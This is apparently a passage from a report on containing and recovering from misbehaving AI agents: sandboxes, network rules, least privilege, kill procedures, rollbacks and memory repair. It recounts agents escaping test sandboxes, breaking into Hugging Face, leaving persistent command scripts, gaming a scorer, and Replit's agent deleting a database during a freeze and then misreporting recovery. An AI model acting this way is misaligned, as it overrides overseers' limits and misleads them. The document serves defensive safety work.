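Isolation also hides the agent from the people protecting the computer. When companies considering Claude Cowork asked why their security software could not monitor activity inside its virtual machine, Anthropic explained that the isolation confining Claude also blocked their software. Administrators can now retrieve logs afterwards, but they cannot watch the agent live.

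A boundary must take effect before the code it is meant to restrict can run. By January 2026, outsiders had reported three flaws in Claude Code that let code from a downloaded project run before the user had agreed to trust the project. Anthropic fixed them by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before it reads the project's settings.

### Limiting network traffic

Network rules can confine an agent even after it has taken over its machine. They usually block every connection except a few allowed by name. In the design proposed in *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), an agent can reach only its model, a gateway to its tools and the service that looks up site addresses. Sandboxes that run code usually have no outside connection.

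In several of the 2026 incidents, the rule was written down but not enforced. *Sandman* (2026), which describes a service that runs sandboxes for training agents, reports the same fault. The team checked six sandboxes labelled as having no outbound access, and all six reached the internet, because only a modified version of the software installed the block. Earlier versions had also blocked some outbound traffic without checking inbound connections, so an unrelated container could run commands inside a sandbox. In a sandbox used for grading, that would have let it change an agent's reward. Installing guards in both directions raised the typical start-up time from 2.2 to 3.7 seconds, a small delay for the added protection.

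METR's software avoids the labelling problem because it does not start a test if any control required at its strict level is missing. If the tester forgets to allow a site the agent needs, the mistake is harder to spot because it shows up only as failed connections while the agent is working. The mistake may make the task impossible, and impossible tasks led several agents to look for other routes. Testers who set tight network rules therefore need to check that the agent can still do its job.

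An allowed site can also be more dangerous than it looks. Claude Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers, so its network filter allowed that traffic. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could instruct Claude to upload the user's other files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The filter let the upload through because the destination was approved. Anthropic now accepts such requests only if they carry the token issued for that session. Anthropic had built the faulty filter itself, while the widely used isolation software around it did not fail.

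### The transitive path

An agent with no internet access may still be able to use a service that has it. OpenAI's arrangement, reduced to three connections, looked like this:

| Connection | Rule |
|---|---|
| Agent → internet | Blocked |
| Agent → package store | Allowed |
| Package store → internet | Allowed |

Each rule is sensible by itself, but together they leave open what security engineers call a transitive path, from the agent through the package store to the internet. Only the store's software, which was supposed to fetch nothing but packages, kept agents off the internet, so a flaw in it was enough to let them out.

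To find such paths, an operator has to list everything the agent can reach, then everything those services can reach, and continue until nothing new appears. A weakness in any one of these services weakens the whole boundary. Raftari similarly argues that reviewers should test what an agent's tools allow together, since each may look acceptable alone.

The operator can cut this path to the internet by filling the package store in advance and disconnecting it. An agent that took over the store would then control little beyond its packages, though agents could not install any package that had been left out. Agents that can write to the store could still leave messages there, so they should have read-only access. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a partial version of this isolation, which can direct package requests to internal copies or fixed snapshots, although some traffic still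 reaches outside services.

A sandboxed agent can also reach the internet indirectly, through its connection to the model. Some AI companies offer a web search tool that runs on their own computers, where the sandbox's network rules do not apply. METR tells testers to treat enabling such a tool as granting network access, and to leave it off in high-risk tests unless the test is about the tool.

### Permissions and credentials

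None of these barriers would have stopped Andrew's gym assistant, because it used only a service it was meant to reach. CoSAI (2026), an industry coalition on AI security, treats the case as a failure of authority, not containment. The assistant's access limited which booking-system functions it could call, but not whose bookings it could cancel.

The remedy is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the permissions its task requires. CoSAI wants each permission tied to a person, an action, a particular resource and a condition. For example, Andrew's assistant might have had permission to cancel only bookings in Andrew's name, and only before the class had started. The gym would have had to enforce these limits. CoSAI also says a helper agent should never have wider authority than the agent that started it.

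Permissions can also change with the task. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes Google's approach, in which an agent's permissions depend on what it is doing and what the user currently wants. An assistant looking up class times, for example, would not have permission to cancel anything. This is safer than one fixed set of permissions, but a program has to work out what the user wants, and it may get that wrong.

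Keeping credentials away from an agent limits what it can leak. *Airlock* (2026) explains how Nvidia's OpenShell does this. The sandbox's only network connection leads to a supervisor program outside it, which checks each request against the operator's rules, adds any password the request needs and opens the real connection. The agent can use the password without holding it, but can still misuse any access the rules permit.

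An operator can restrict only the credentials it hands out. In Google's incident, Gemini guessed one organisation's password and entered the other two with credentials it found in public code repositories, according to press reports that Raftari collected. OpenAI's agents also found working Hugging Face credentials on the internet. Least privilege at Google or OpenAI could not have limited the access those credentials gave, but a closed network would have stopped the agents from reaching the accounts.

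Narrow permissions also mean more interruptions, but a firmer boundary around the agent can reduce them. Claude Code originally asked its user before changing a file, running a command or using the network. Users approved about 93% of these requests, and the more requests they saw, the less attention they paid to each. Anthropic then let the agent work freely inside a sandbox with the network off by default, which cut requests by 84%.

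### Written scope

A written statement of scope takes only a few sentences and can cover things that a network rule cannot, such as deceiving a volunteer programmer. Its effectiveness depends on how well the model follows it. A note forbidding access stopped Claude Opus 4.7 completely in Anthropic's replays, but Mythos 5 sometimes attacked even after reading "DO NOT ATTACK".

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) tells testers to write "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access". The instruction still applies if someone has left a connection open. The description would then be false, and it may lead the model to conclude that the internet it has found is simulated, as happened in Anthropic's own incidents.

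OpenAI's evidence for this kind of layer is that attacks on infrastructure fell a hundredfold when it used its customers' harness and standing instructions. It changed both together, so its early experiments do not show how much the instructions alone achieved.

A hundredfold reduction may still not be enough for a very large test. If one agent in ten attacked infrastructure before the change, one in a thousand would afterward. In a test with 20,000 agents, 20 would still attack, and one agent can help many others. At OpenAI, credentials that one agent discovered were useful to hundreds of others.

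### Would the shipped safeguards have worked?

Anthropic and OpenAI had switched off many of the safeguards that their customers get, so both companies later tested those safeguards on records of the incidents. Anthropic first tested the filters that stop Claude from helping with cyberattacks. They would have blocked all three incidents it examined, usually almost at once, because the instructions described an attack exercise. Even when the filters checked only the model's actions, they flagged more than 40% of its turns in each run, and one flagged turn is enough to end a session.

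Auto mode, the Claude Code safeguard that checks actions before they run, did less well.

| Model | Actions auto mode would have blocked | What the model usually did after a block |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 66% | Tried similar actions and met further blocks |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55% | Stopped attacking the real company |
| Internal research model | 7% | Gave up the attack |

Anthropic concludes that auto mode would have stopped the attacks by Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7 but could not be relied on to stop the research model. At a block rate of 7%, auto mode would block about one action in 14, and the model could have done harm before the first block. The run looked like an ordinary hacking exercise, which auto mode's instructions allow. The findings about what happened after a block come from a few replays.

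OpenAI ran a similar check with the tool that reviews risky actions in Codex, its coding agent. In preliminary experiments, the tool would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run tested.

These results are more reassuring about ordinary customers than about tests. A filter that blocks a hacking exercise based on its instructions would prevent the exercise from taking place, so Anthropic leaves both of its safeguards out of cybersecurity tests. It has since built a separate filter for attempts to leave the test environment, and says this filter reliably catches the behaviour in its incidents.

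### Releasing a model in stages

Staged release limits who can use a model while its maker learns what the model does. In April 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos Preview could do too much damage for a general release. It gave the model to selected organisations through Project Glasswing so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software first.

CoSAI recounts that in early testing, a simulated user asked Mythos Preview to get out of a container and send a message. The researcher learned that it had succeeded when an email arrived during lunch in a park. Without being asked, the model had also posted details of its method on several public websites. It did not reach its own weights or Anthropic's internal systems.

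On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. The company's announcement, "Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5" (June 2026), describes safeguards that send some requests to a weaker model. Selected partners could use Mythos 5 without the cybersecurity filters. The wider release therefore depended on adding filters, which did not remove the model's underlying ability.

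Anthropic had said that wider release would become appropriate as defenders strengthened important systems and safeguards matured. Both conditions are harder to check than whether a modified mosquito has survived a cage trial. Two months is a short time for the world's software to become safer, and it is hard to say how much the delay achieved.

Holding back a public release also does nothing to prevent harm during testing, when safeguards can be at their weakest even though users may be fewest. The incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI and AISI all happened among the small group of people who had the models without their usual filters.

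The method suits models that stay on their maker's servers. Anthropic can change Fable 5's filters or switch the model off, but anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can run it without filters. The Singapore Consensus likewise concludes that developers alone cannot enforce permissions once open-weight agents are common.

### What changed after the incidents

Anthropic admits that its tests relied largely on one layer, the configuration of the environment. It paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and wrote rules for the organisations that run them. By default, a test can now connect only to the model, and the key for that connection stays outside the sandbox. Before every test, testers must confirm that the sandbox is closed and the task can be solved. They should also have the model try to break out under close supervision, without internet access and ideally inside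 a second sandbox.

Anthropic also searched its recent internal tests and found no case of a model breaking through its sandbox software to reach forbidden outside systems. It did find several misconfigurations that models had used, but none had led to a breach outside the sandbox. The company has moved its riskiest internal cybersecurity tests to stronger isolation and now blocks outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default.

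OpenAI's main change is to bar high-risk agents from reaching the internet through other services as well as directly. If a task needs web pages, the agents can get them only from a service that holds stored copies. They must also run in virtual machines, with separate network controls at the sandbox and the cluster. OpenAI is also trying to prevent agents from changing those controls, because on July 19 agents created new public entry points to part of its cloud systems.

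Two layers of control help most when they fail for different reasons. If each fails once in 100 attempts and the failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000. If both depend on the same password or the same faulty service, that rate may be as high as once in 100. OpenAI's July network had several controls, but the package store was a way around them.

AISI no longer allows internet access by default in this kind of test, and staff now have to justify it. It is also adding the finer network controls it already used in all its other evaluations, and checking that tasks can be solved by the intended route. Restricting access makes the tests somewhat less realistic. Human attackers can use the whole internet, so a test without it may underestimate what a model could help them do.

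These accounts come from the organisations themselves, and some of the work was unfinished when they published. Anthropic, for instance, was still writing rules for partners who use Mythos 5 without its cybersecurity filters.

### Is hardening a losing battle?

Ajeya Cotra of METR, one of the three outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face incident, told Axios that focusing only on securing test environments is a "losing battle". A company can strengthen its sandboxes, she argued, but its agents will be much more capable in six months. If they have the same motives, they will look just as hard for holes and be better at finding them. She wants AI companies, researchers and governments to develop ways to make models that are not driven to cheat, with minimum standards that apply to everyone.

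The agents' persistence in July supports her. Wijk and colleagues report that after finding a way to cheat, the agents spent days trying to make the scorer accept it. Closing the package store would have kept them off the internet, but it would not have changed what they were trying to do.

The incidents give more support to isolation. Anthropic's models had an open connection and, according to Google, so did Gemini. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) attributes Meta's case to a misconfigured sandbox, and AISI had provided internet access on purpose. Only OpenAI's incident is known to have required agents to break through a barrier, and that barrier included a service with internet access.

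Cotra's argument is about future agents, though, and incidents in which access was left open provide little evidence of how well a closed boundary would hold. The best reply to her is that some kinds of hardening do not depend on outwitting the agent. A more capable agent will find more flaws in a package store, but it can't use them to reach the internet if the store has no route there. Removing connections should therefore stay effective longer than filtering them.

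That reply works for a test, where the tester can supply everything the agent needs. It is much weaker for agents doing ordinary work, which need live systems and other people's services. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* notes that only some of Anthropic's internal agents run in sandboxes. An assistant like Andrew's did harm through the same connection that makes it useful, so more depends on the model's own restraint and on checks by the services it connects to.

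## Stopping an agent and undoing what it did

When a boundary fails, someone has to stop the agent and then repair what it changed. An operator can end any program on their own machines, but an agent that has worked on a network for hours may have started other programs that keep running without it.

### Four ways to stop an agent

The most direct way to stop an agent is to end its process, the running program that contains the agent's loop. The model then gets no further input and the agent takes no further action. However, its helper agents may keep running, and any job it scheduled for later may still run. Some cluster software also restarts programs that stop, because they have usually crashed.

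In July, OpenAI's agents put a small script on Hugging Face's servers. According to OpenAI, the script checked a public dataset every five seconds for new commands and ran them. If someone had stopped the agent that installed it, the script would have kept running, and any other agent that could write to the dataset could still have sent it commands.

Revoking credentials works even when nobody knows where all the copies of an agent are running, because the services the copies use start refusing their requests. But responders can revoke only the credentials they have found. On July 9, OpenAI's agents got the package store to issue access tokens that were valid for a year, so the tokens could have outlasted the agents by many months.

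Responders can also cut the network. This isolates even programs they don't know about and leaves the machines on for investigators to examine. But it interrupts everyone else's work, and an agent can still delete files on its own machine. On July 20, OpenAI at first blocked all outgoing connections from the sandboxes in its research environment.

When many agents share a task or a model, the operator may have to halt every run of that type. OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym runs in progress and also changed its systems so that no one, including colleagues who had not heard about the incident, could start the test again. OpenAI is now building tools to find and halt tests across the company by type of work, agent or test.

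Responders usually need several of these methods, and the order matters. If they end a process before revoking its password, a surviving helper with the same password may start a replacement. They also need to save logs and disks before wiping anything, or they may never learn what else the agent left behind.

### When stopping does harm

Wang, Singhal and colleagues (2025) describe *MI9*, a framework for supervising agents while they run. They warn against stopping a trading agent halfway through its work. Suppose the agent has bought $10 million of shares and is about to make a second trade that would pay out if their price fell. Stopping it then would leave its owner exposed to the full loss from any fall.

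Wang and colleagues, who wrote the paper at the bank Barclays, propose four levels of containment short of ending the process:

1. The agent keeps working, but the system records more of what it does and a person checks high-risk decisions.
2. The agent finishes its current task but cannot make new plans or change its goals until a person has reviewed it.
3. The agent loses some of its tools or gets read-only versions of them.
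4. The agent moves to a controlled environment where its tools return realistic replies but have no effect outside.

For the trading agent, the second level would let the protective trade go through but block the next purchase. Restrictions may also have to apply to an agent's helpers, since an agent that has lost a tool could otherwise ask a helper to use it. Wang and colleagues would end the process only for critical violations, when the four levels have failed.

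That order suits a bank better than a hacking test. The second level makes sense only if the current task is safe to finish, but on July 11 the agents were breaking into Hugging Face. Nobody outside OpenAI depended on those runs, so stopping them abruptly would have done little harm. An operator should decide in advance which agents are dangerous to interrupt and stop the others immediately.

The evidence for MI9 comes from 1,033 invented scenarios in which one language model wrote the agents' logs and another judged the results. MI9 detected 99.8% of the violations but blocked only about 58% of the attempts while they were under way. A real agent might also behave differently at the fourth level if it recognised the replies as fake.

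### Who decides, and who has to know

OpenAI now sets time limits for responding to alerts. Its monitors are meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of flagging something. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour, and that person can end the experiment. OpenAI expects the teams to pause the activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

The rule makes pausing the default when people are unsure. It might not have changed the June 27 decision to let a test continue after responders found the message board. They had traced the activity to a known test and may have thought that explained it. The time limits are also long for software, since staff who used both periods in full would take an hour, and Palisade's agents needed only 30 to 60 minutes to install a copy on another machine. OpenAI is working on a system that would end a test automatically if nobody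 answered the page.

The victims may also need to act, since only they can revoke their credentials and check their servers. OpenAI's new procedure will specify who decides whether to notify them. OpenAI told JFrog, which makes the package store, about the flaws its agents had found, so that JFrog could fix them for its other customers.

California has required developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents since January 1, 2026. Under the statute, as published by Counsel Stack, they must report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an authority such as the police within 24 hours. The law also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, and CalMatters (2025) reports fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a framework.

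According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), one kind of reportable incident is a loss of control over a model that causes death or bodily injury. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so it would not have qualified on that ground. The reports also go to public authorities, not to the organisation that an agent broke into. Data breach laws generally require whoever held people's data to inform them. In a case like this one, that could be the organisation that was attacked, which may not know whose agents were responsible.

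### What an agent's owner can take back

An agent's actions fall roughly into three classes. Owners can reverse some of them exactly, such as an edit to a private file with a saved copy. They can only compensate for others, as when a shop refunds a mistaken charge. The rest are irreversible, such as posting a public message, because deleting it does not make its readers forget it.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for an exact reversal. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full. Whoever wants to reverse the action must already have the authority to write that state back. And no outsider can have seen the changed state or acted on it. Andrew's gym assistant failed the second condition, because it could remove a stranger from the class but could not put them back.

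Waghmare and Sufi provisionally sorted 536 agent tools into five classes by how reversible their effects are. Of the 203 tools that change something, 115 (57%) are in the worst class, irreversible, which includes sending content to outsiders. These labels are rough. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them with an AI's help, he agreed with 75 and chose a worse class for 67 of the other 73. The share of irreversible tools may therefore be higher than 57%.

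An operator can use such classes to plan a task. An agent that has to update records and tell customers about the changes can make the updates first, let a person check them, and send the messages last. If the person finds a mistake, the updates can still be reversed.

### Snapshots, logs and compensating actions

A snapshot is a complete copy of a system at one moment. Restoring it is simple, but it erases every later change, including other people's work. Waghmare and Sufi tested this with files that an agent had edited and a person had then changed. Restoring the snapshot brought back the original text but deleted the person's addition. A program that compared all three versions kept the addition when it was in a separate paragraph. When the two edits overlapped, the program left the conflict unresolved.

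A transaction log is a database's running record of changes. Administrators can restore an earlier snapshot and then replay the log up to just before the agent acted. If the log shows who made each change and what was there before, they may be able to reverse only the agent's changes. They need to keep the log where the agent cannot alter it.

Compensating actions are for steps that nobody can simply erase. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described them in *Sagas*, a 1987 paper about database jobs that took hours. A long job could block everyone else from the records it was using, so they split it into short steps, T1, T2 and so on, and gave each step a compensating action, C1, C2 and so on. If the job fails after three steps, the system runs:

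T1, T2, T3, C3, C2, C1

One of their examples is an airline reservation. If T1 books a seat, C1 subtracts one from the current number of bookings. It must not restore the number from before T1, because other passengers may have booked since then. This leaves the database in a correct state, though not the one it was in before T1.

### A worked example

Suppose a company that sells booking software to gyms assigns an agent to correct one customer's address. Instead, at 2:00 a.m., the agent changes the renewal dates of 1,500 customers. It then emails 200 of them to say that their subscriptions have expired, replaces the key that the company's website uses to take payments, and publishes a faulty version of the company's software package on PyPI. By the time staff find out at 9:00 a.m., customers have made 40 ordinary changes to the same database.

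The staff first revoke the agent's credentials, stop it and its helpers, and save the logs. Then they repair its four actions in this order:

| Action | Class | Repair | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published a package | Irreversible | Withdraw it, warn users and publish a corrected version | Copies that people have already installed |
| Rotated a key | Compensable | Issue a third key and revoke the other two | Payments that failed overnight |
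| Edited the database | Mostly reversible | Reverse the agent's changes and keep the other 40 | Decisions people made using the wrong dates |
| Sent 200 emails | Irreversible | Send a correction | Customers who have cancelled or who miss the correction |

The package comes first because strangers are still downloading it. When Mythos 5 published its malicious package, 15 outside systems installed it in about an hour, and this one has been available for seven hours. PyPI does not let anyone reuse the version number of a deleted release, so the corrected package needs a new version number.

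A third key is safer than the old one, though putting the old one back might get payments working sooner. The agent has had access to both existing keys and may have copied them. If the key had encrypted stored data instead of authorising payments, the staff would have to keep the old one until they had re-encrypted everything, because destroying it too early could make the data permanently unreadable.

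They should use the log to reverse the agent's database edits one at a time, because restoring the snapshot from before 2:00 would also erase the customers' 40 changes. If a customer has since changed one of the same renewal dates, a person has to decide which date is right.

The staff deal with the emails last, because the correction should give each customer the right renewal date, and they cannot be sure of those dates until they have repaired the records. A saga would instead compensate for the four actions in strict reverse order, with the emails before the database. Some customers will have cancelled by the time the correction goes out. The company can offer them their old terms, but they may not come back.

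If the mail system had held the 200 emails until a person approved them, the staff could simply have deleted them.

### Systems that let agents undo things

In 2024, Shishir Patil and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, built GoEX, an early prototype of an undo system for language models. It let a model act before a person checked the result. The person could then undo the action if it was reversible, and GoEX tried to limit the possible damage from actions that weren't.

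A service can make this easier by offering its own undo. *NaSh* (2025) proposes that developers write an undo routine for each request their service accepts, and that every reply include how long the undo will work. If a booking service allows ten minutes and the payment company behind it allows five, the reply gives the agent a limit of five minutes. But the agent that makes the mistake often belongs to a different organisation from the one that would have to write the routine.

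*POLAR* (2026) reviews two other systems that apply sagas to agents. SagaLLM uses a language model to write the compensating actions when it plans the job, then runs them in reverse order if something fails. STRATUS keeps a stack of the actions its agents have taken, and a separate undo agent reverses them if a measure of severity gets worse. POLAR itself checks before each action whether some sequence of steps could reverse it, and rejects the action if its reversibility score is too low.

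Restoring only the environment can confuse an agent whose context still records creating a file that no longer exists. *AgentRewind* (2026) therefore restores the agent's context and environment together, while keeping some information from the failed attempt. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) lets the agent request a rollback by giving a reason. Both systems are mainly meant to help an agent recover from a bad approach, but an agent that is overreaching to finish its task has little reason to request a rollback.

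Waghmare and Sufi also tested a guard that asks a person to approve risky actions. Once an agent has read any data, the guard treats sending anything to an unapproved destination as irreversible. They applied it to 2,158 recorded runs. In 29 of these, they could link a successful attack to a particular action. The guard would have asked for approval before all 29 actions, while a simpler rule based on whether a tool reads or writes would have asked before 18. Across 1,209 ordinary runs, the guard needed only nine more approvals than the simpler rule.

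All 11 extra cases depended on treating a request for a web page as a possible leak. The replay also cannot show whether a person would have refused permission. Users of Claude Code approved about 93% of permission requests, so a person who is asked may still let the agent proceed.

Few systems for long-running agents can undo an agent's actions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, found some form of rollback in 27. Most of the systems described here restore files or internal records. The survey found that undoing an external effect, such as a payment, is even rarer.

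### Repairing an agent's memory

Agents that save notes are harder to repair, because a false entry can shape later notes. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same text can be harmless in one conversation, unsafe as a saved memory, and a critical risk once the agent has turned it into a rule or a skill (a saved, reusable procedure). By then, deleting the original entry may not change what the agent does.

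*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) describes an agent that had to name a new button on a web page. The button was labeled "Attach to Private Task", but a corrupted memory recorded it as "Add to Private Task". From that memory the agent derived a second, describing where the button appeared, and a third, summing up the answer. With all three in place, it repeated the wrong name. Methods that only deleted the three memories did not recover the right answer. The paper's method deleted them, replayed the relevant part of the agent's history with the correct label, and generated replacements. The agent then gave the right answer, and its other memories were intact.

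During a repair, the agent may keep acting on memory entries that nobody has checked yet. *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) therefore withdraws everything derived from the bad entry first, then rebuilds each item and returns it to use only after checking it. In systems without this kind of repair, 69.8–94.3% of the invalid memories remained exposed to the agent. The method reduced that share to zero when it had a complete record of which memories had influenced which, but few real agents are likely to have such a record.

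When a fact in an agent's memory is corrected, some of the memories derived from it can still be right. Suppose an agent has noted that a gym opens on Saturdays and on Sundays, and has concluded that it opens at weekends. If the Sunday note proves false, the conclusion still holds for a member who can come on either day. *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026) distinguishes all the memories derived from a corrected fact from those whose answer changes. Only those whose answer changes need rewriting, but an operator has to check every derived memory to find them.

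Scanning memories for suspicious content works badly. *memorywire* (2026) describes a test in which researchers planted 30 false or harmful entries in an agent's memory and then tried to clean it. They scored each method on how well it removed the bad entries, kept the good ones and stopped the bad ones from returning. Doing nothing and wiping everything both score zero. A set of content detectors scored 0.036, because they look for things like injected commands and leaked passwords, while the planted entries were plausible false statements. Tracing where each entry came from worked best, although the same team built both the test and the memory format used for the tracing.

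Operators should also not rely on an agent's report that it has forgotten something. *MemSecBench* (2026) compares the stored memories before and after a repair, without relying on the agent's claims or its delete commands. Even if the comparison finds no problem, it covers only one moment, and Chen and colleagues found little research on whether a repair lasts once the agent starts learning again. They observe that proving a recovery means checking every place where the bad information could return, whereas one successful path is enough to prove an attack.

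### Knight Capital in 2012

Undoing a change can make matters worse, as it did at Knight Capital, an American brokerage that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. No AI was involved. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order against the firm by the SEC, the US market regulator, reconstructs what happened.

Knight's order system ran on eight servers and split customers' orders into smaller ones. The servers still had an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, programmers moved the part that told Power Peg when an order was complete, and nobody tested Power Peg afterwards. In July 2012, Knight prepared new code to replace Power Peg. The new code reused a flag (a yes-or-no marker on each order) that had once switched Power Peg on.

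Technicians installed the new code over several days, starting on July 27, but missed one server, and nobody checked their work. On August 1, starting at about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled". The emails were not designed as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.

When trading began, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which could no longer detect when an order was complete and kept sending more. Trying to fix the problem, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven working servers. The incoming orders still carried the flag, and the old function was still installed, so those servers began running Power Peg too.

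In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders turned into more than 4 million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of others by mistake. It lost more than $460 million getting out of these positions, and later agreed to pay $12 million to settle the SEC's charges (SEC, 2013).

The staff had restored the old program without changing the orders it was receiving. A rollback is safe only if it restores everything that has to work together and the earlier state was safe. Knight's earlier state was not safe, because the faulty function had been there for years. Disconnecting the servers from the market would have stopped the losses without anyone having to understand the cause. According to the SEC, Knight had no clear guidance for its technicians on when to disconnect them.

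Knight's trading system also acted too fast for a rule that gives people 30 minutes to decide. An agent that fast needs an automatic limit that takes effect before people decide. The SEC suggested one that would have worked here, a check comparing the orders leaving the system with those that had entered it.

### The database that Replit's agent deleted

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was testing Replit's coding agent. He had declared a freeze on all changes by the agent, but Fortune (2025) reports that it deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

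When Lemkin questioned it, the agent said it had run commands without permission and "panicked" when its queries came back empty. It also said it had destroyed months of work and that a rollback would not help. Lemkin tried to recover the data anyway and succeeded. Replit had already documented that rollbacks included database changes, according to The Stack. The agent was wrong about its own platform, and if Lemkin had believed it, he might have lost recoverable data.

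The freeze had been only an instruction. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced the company would automatically separate the development database from the live one. He also promised better rollbacks and a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* now describes snapshots that include the code, the files, the conversation with the agent and any connected databases.

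Replit also states that its agent cannot modify a live database. The agent can still change one indirectly, because changes to the structure of the development database carry over when the user publishes. If the agent deletes a column from the development database and the user publishes without noticing, the live database loses that column too.

In a similar case in April 2026, an agent running in the coding tool Cursor deleted the live database of a company called PocketOS. The cloud provider Railway hosted the database. Abdelwahab, an engineer at Railway, explains that when a person deletes a project through Railway's website, the company waits 48 hours before erasing it. The agent used an older API route that did not have that delay. According to Tom's Hardware, Railway first said it could not recover the data but then restored it, apparently in full. 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor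 goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* says the data came from backups that Railway keeps at another site in case of disaster.

Both companies got their data back because the agent had not destroyed every copy. Railway had built its protections into its web interface, but agents tend to use the API, so it has since extended the 48-hour delay to the API.

### Withdrawing a model

Stopping an agent leaves its model available for the next run. If the model is the problem, its developer has to withdraw it, which means finding every copy of the weights and every system that uses them. After the July incident, OpenAI moved the weights of the internal model and closely related models to restricted storage, deleted the copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys. Even so, OpenAI did not find the last copy in use until July 29.

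The developer also has to trace derivative models, which requires a record of what it trained on what. Some derivatives are versions it trained further from the same weights. Others have separate weights but were trained on the first model's output, a technique called distillation. These are harder to find because nothing in the file shows the connection. As with an agent's memories, a derivative may or may not have inherited the fault. Until the developer knows, it is safer to stop the derivatives too, as OpenAI did.

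Withdrawing one model also does not remove the material its agents left behind. Agents running on another model can use that material, as happened at OpenAI on July 19.

A company can withdraw a closed model because customers can use it only by sending requests to the company's servers. Once the company refuses those requests, the customers' agents stop working, whether or not the customers agree. With an open-weight model, each user has a copy of the model file. The developer can delete its own copy and ask hosting sites to do the same, but it cannot delete users' copies, and people may already have made modified versions under other names.

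In 2023, someone leaked the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model, which Meta had given only to approved researchers. Meta asked websites to take down links to the files, but people had already downloaded and shared them.

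## Removing a population that has established itself

A government cannot recall an introduced species, just as Meta could not recall its leaked model. Getting rid of an established population requires removing every member and leaving no source from which the species could return. Ecologists call this eradication, and they have tried it often enough to know when it tends to work.

### What eradication requires

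Bomford and O'Brien (2020), in *Eradication of Australia's Vertebrate Pests*, a study they first wrote in the 1990s, give three conditions that no campaign can do without:

1. People remove animals faster than the survivors replace them, however few are left.
2. No animals arrive from outside.
3. Every animal that can breed is at risk of removal.

Whether eradication is worth trying depends on three more conditions. People must be able to detect the animals when they are scarce. The benefits of eradication must justify its cost when compared with just keeping numbers down. The campaign also needs political and public support that lasts after most of the damage has stopped.

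The first condition is very hard to meet. As animals get scarcer, each takes longer to find, and the survivors have more food and breed faster. Hunters needed 12 years to clear feral goats from Raoul Island in New Zealand, which covers less than 30 square kilometres. The surviving goats learned to avoid hunters and dogs, and their birth rate doubled as the vegetation grew back. Finding the last goat took 1,000 days of hunters' work.

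Some methods avoid this problem. Hunters elsewhere have put radio collars on "Judas goats", which join the remaining wild goats and reveal where they are. This fails with feral pigs because they are less sociable. Landcare Research, a New Zealand institute, mentions that some species, such as rodents that eat poisoned bait dropped from aircraft, need only one treatment. If the bait reaches every rodent, none has time to learn or breed.

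If new arrivals keep coming, the same species may have to be eradicated repeatedly, as in California. Bomford and O'Brien cite a count of 27 "successful" insect eradications there, 15 of which were of the same fruit fly.

### Size and isolation

Rejmánek and Pitcairn (2002) compared attempts to eradicate weeds in California. EPPO, the plant-health organisation for Europe and the Mediterranean, summarises success rates there by the area infested:

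| Area infested | Share eradicated |
|---|---|
| Under 1 hectare | Almost all |
| 1–100 hectares | About 30% |
| 100–1,000 hectares | About 25% |

Most of the drop in the success rate comes at about one hectare, an area that a few people can search on foot. Above 1,000 hectares, Rejmánek and Pitcairn doubted that eradication was realistic. The rates for large areas may also overestimate the chance of success, since managers seldom attempt a case that looks hopeless.

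EPPO's *When are eradication campaigns successful?* (2012) describes a broader test, in which Pluess and colleagues examined four factors across 136 campaigns against 75 species of invertebrates, plants and plant diseases. Only the extent of the infestation was related to success. A quick reaction made no measurable difference by itself, perhaps because its main benefit is catching the infestation while it is still small.

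Eradication campaigns on islands succeed much more often than those against California's larger weed infestations. Spatz, Holmes and colleagues (2022), in *The global contribution of invasive vertebrate eradication*, compiled records of more than a century of attempts to remove introduced vertebrates from islands. The American Bird Conservancy's *New Study Shows Eradicating Invasive Species from Islands Produces Global Impact* puts the totals at 1,550 attempts on 998 islands, with an 88% success rate. An island both limits a population's size and keeps replacements from arriving, so we cannot tell from this rate which matters more.

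How far a species travels can matter more than how fast it breeds when people try to remove it. Bomford and O'Brien describe how Britain got rid of muskrats and coypu, two large rodents that breed quickly but spread slowly. A British campaign against mink failed because mink travel much further, even though they breed more slowly.

### A seaweed that California caught early

In 1984 a hardy aquarium strain of the seaweed *Caulerpa taxifolia* turned up in the Mediterranean off Monaco, in a patch of about one square metre. Scientists and officials argued for years about whether it mattered. By the end of 2000 the seaweed had colonised about 13,000 hectares of seabed off six countries.

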